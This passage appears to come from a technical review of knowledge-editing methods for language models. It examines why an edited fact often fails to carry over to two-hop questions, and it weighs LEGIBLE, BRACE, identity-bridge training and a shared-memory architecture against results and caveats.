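If the bridge's state determines whether a fact propagates, methods that bring that state closer to the new entity should do better, whatever loss they use. For each trained model, Shi took the layers that the second hop uses and computed the share in which the bridge's state was closer to the new entity than to the old one. The correlation between this share and accuracy on bridge questions was 0.95 across 18 versions of Qwen2.5-7B, 0.84 across 14 versions of Llama-3-8B, and 0.89 across 14 versions of Qwen3-8B.

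A correlation of 0.95 overstates the amount of independent evidence. The points include LEGIBLE at several weights and the models from the swapped-target experiment, all of which Shi produced with the same loss. Most of the other methods are close together, with the bridge nearer the new entity in about half of the layers and accuracies between 18% and 36%. The line therefore depends heavily on a few points at the upper end, and nearly all of those come from training directly on the quantity on the horizontal axis. AlphaEdit is the valuable exception, because it moves the bridge without a loss that targets it, and its accuracy still matches the line's prediction.

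### Conditions on the method

LEGIBLE comes from a single-author preprint of November 2026, and most of its results use a separate adapter for each edit. A developer would want thousands of facts in the same weights, a setting in which deductive closure training lost much of its accuracy. There is some evidence that LEGIBLE also works less well on many facts at once. When Shi retrained Qwen2.5-7B on all 213 familiar facts together, accuracy with unseen relations rose from 75% to 81%, compared with 89% when he retrained on them one at a time.

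The method also needs an object that the model already represents well. "This is about Japan" gives a useful target because the model encodes many facts about Japan, but the same sentence about a company founded last week would give a target containing little information. Facts that don't fit the form of subject, relation and object, such as a new rule or a news report, have no obvious bridge phrase to train. Even with familiar objects, accuracy can be low. On Controlled RippleEdit, where each story links an invented subject to three real entities, LEGIBLE raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy only from 8% to 34% on in-domain questions and from 4% to 21% on out-of-domain ones. PropMEND's hypernetwork reached 64% in domain with a smaller model, after training on thousands of similar stories.

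Each model needs its own layer (18 for Llama-3-8B and 26 for Qwen3-8B), chosen using chains that the model already answers correctly. Shi applied one rule to all the models and fixed it before running the tests, so he didn't tune the layer to the results. But the questions are short factual chains, nearly all with two hops and a single correct name, so they don't show whether the new citizenship would influence a long piece of writing or a judgement about how likely Ines Okafor is to speak Japanese.

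### Aligning the bridge through the data

Changing the training text, rather than targeting hidden states directly, may make the model represent the bridge entity consistently. BRACE, a method by Tang and colleagues (2026), attaches descriptions from one shared pool to the bridge entity wherever it appears, as in "the Japanese automotive manufacturer Toyota". The same words then surround the entity when it is the answer to one fact and when it is the subject of another, which should encourage the model to represent it similarly in both roles.

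In Shi's tests, BRACE scored 36% to 37% on bridge questions, a little above plain fine-tuning and about half of LEGIBLE's score. The bridge was no closer to the new entity than after plain fine-tuning. These tests don't quite match BRACE's purpose, because it was built for chains in which both facts are new, so that training can add descriptions to the bridge in both. In MQuAKE the second fact usually comes from pretraining, so Shi had to substitute about six known facts about the bridge. He also had to remove descriptions that gave away the answer and allow longer outputs, because the trained models put a description in front of every name.

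*Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) reports more success with a simpler change, in artificial tasks. It adds training examples in which the model must return the bridge entity it is given, the equivalent of "Japan → Japan". Without these examples, a model can learn "Okafor → Japan" and "Japan → Tokyo" using unrelated internal features. The added examples link the two, and the model can then answer two-hop questions it wasn't trained on.

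### A memory that later layers can reread

The need for a special loss may also depend on how the network stores facts. In an ordinary transformer each layer has its own weights, so a change to the layer that handles a first hop is unavailable to the layers above it. Niu (2026), in *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking*, compared this design with three alternatives in small models trained from scratch on an artificial set of facts. Some models passed their hidden states through the same three layers four times. Some had a shared memory, a bank of 128 small networks that the model consults at three points on the way to an answer. Niu edited a single fact and checked whether two-hop answers changed to match, counting only questions that the model had answered correctly before and edits that succeeded on the direct question. The ranges cover five training runs:

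| Layers | No shared memory | Shared memory |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve different layers | 0–3% | 71–96% |
| Three layers used four times | 4–30% | 78–92% |

With the memory, simple edits propagated without a training loss on hidden states or text about consequences. In the models that combined the memory with repeated layers, the same small network supplied a fact both for direct questions and as the second hop of a question, so one edit changed both uses. A coarser memory with 13 networks still averaged 78%, compared with 86% for the version with 128.

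The 0–3% for ordinary transformers is weaker evidence than it looks. Those models never learned to answer unfamiliar two-hop questions, so Niu had to test them on a kind they had trained on. They had probably memorised many of those answers, and editing a fact couldn't change an answer that didn't depend on it. The models with repeated layers are a fairer comparison because they had learned to chain facts, and their edits still rarely propagated. However, Niu edited a different part of the network in the models without memory and searched less thoroughly for a better place to edit. All the models are small and their facts artificial, so it is unknown whether adding such a memory to a large pretrained model would have the same effect.
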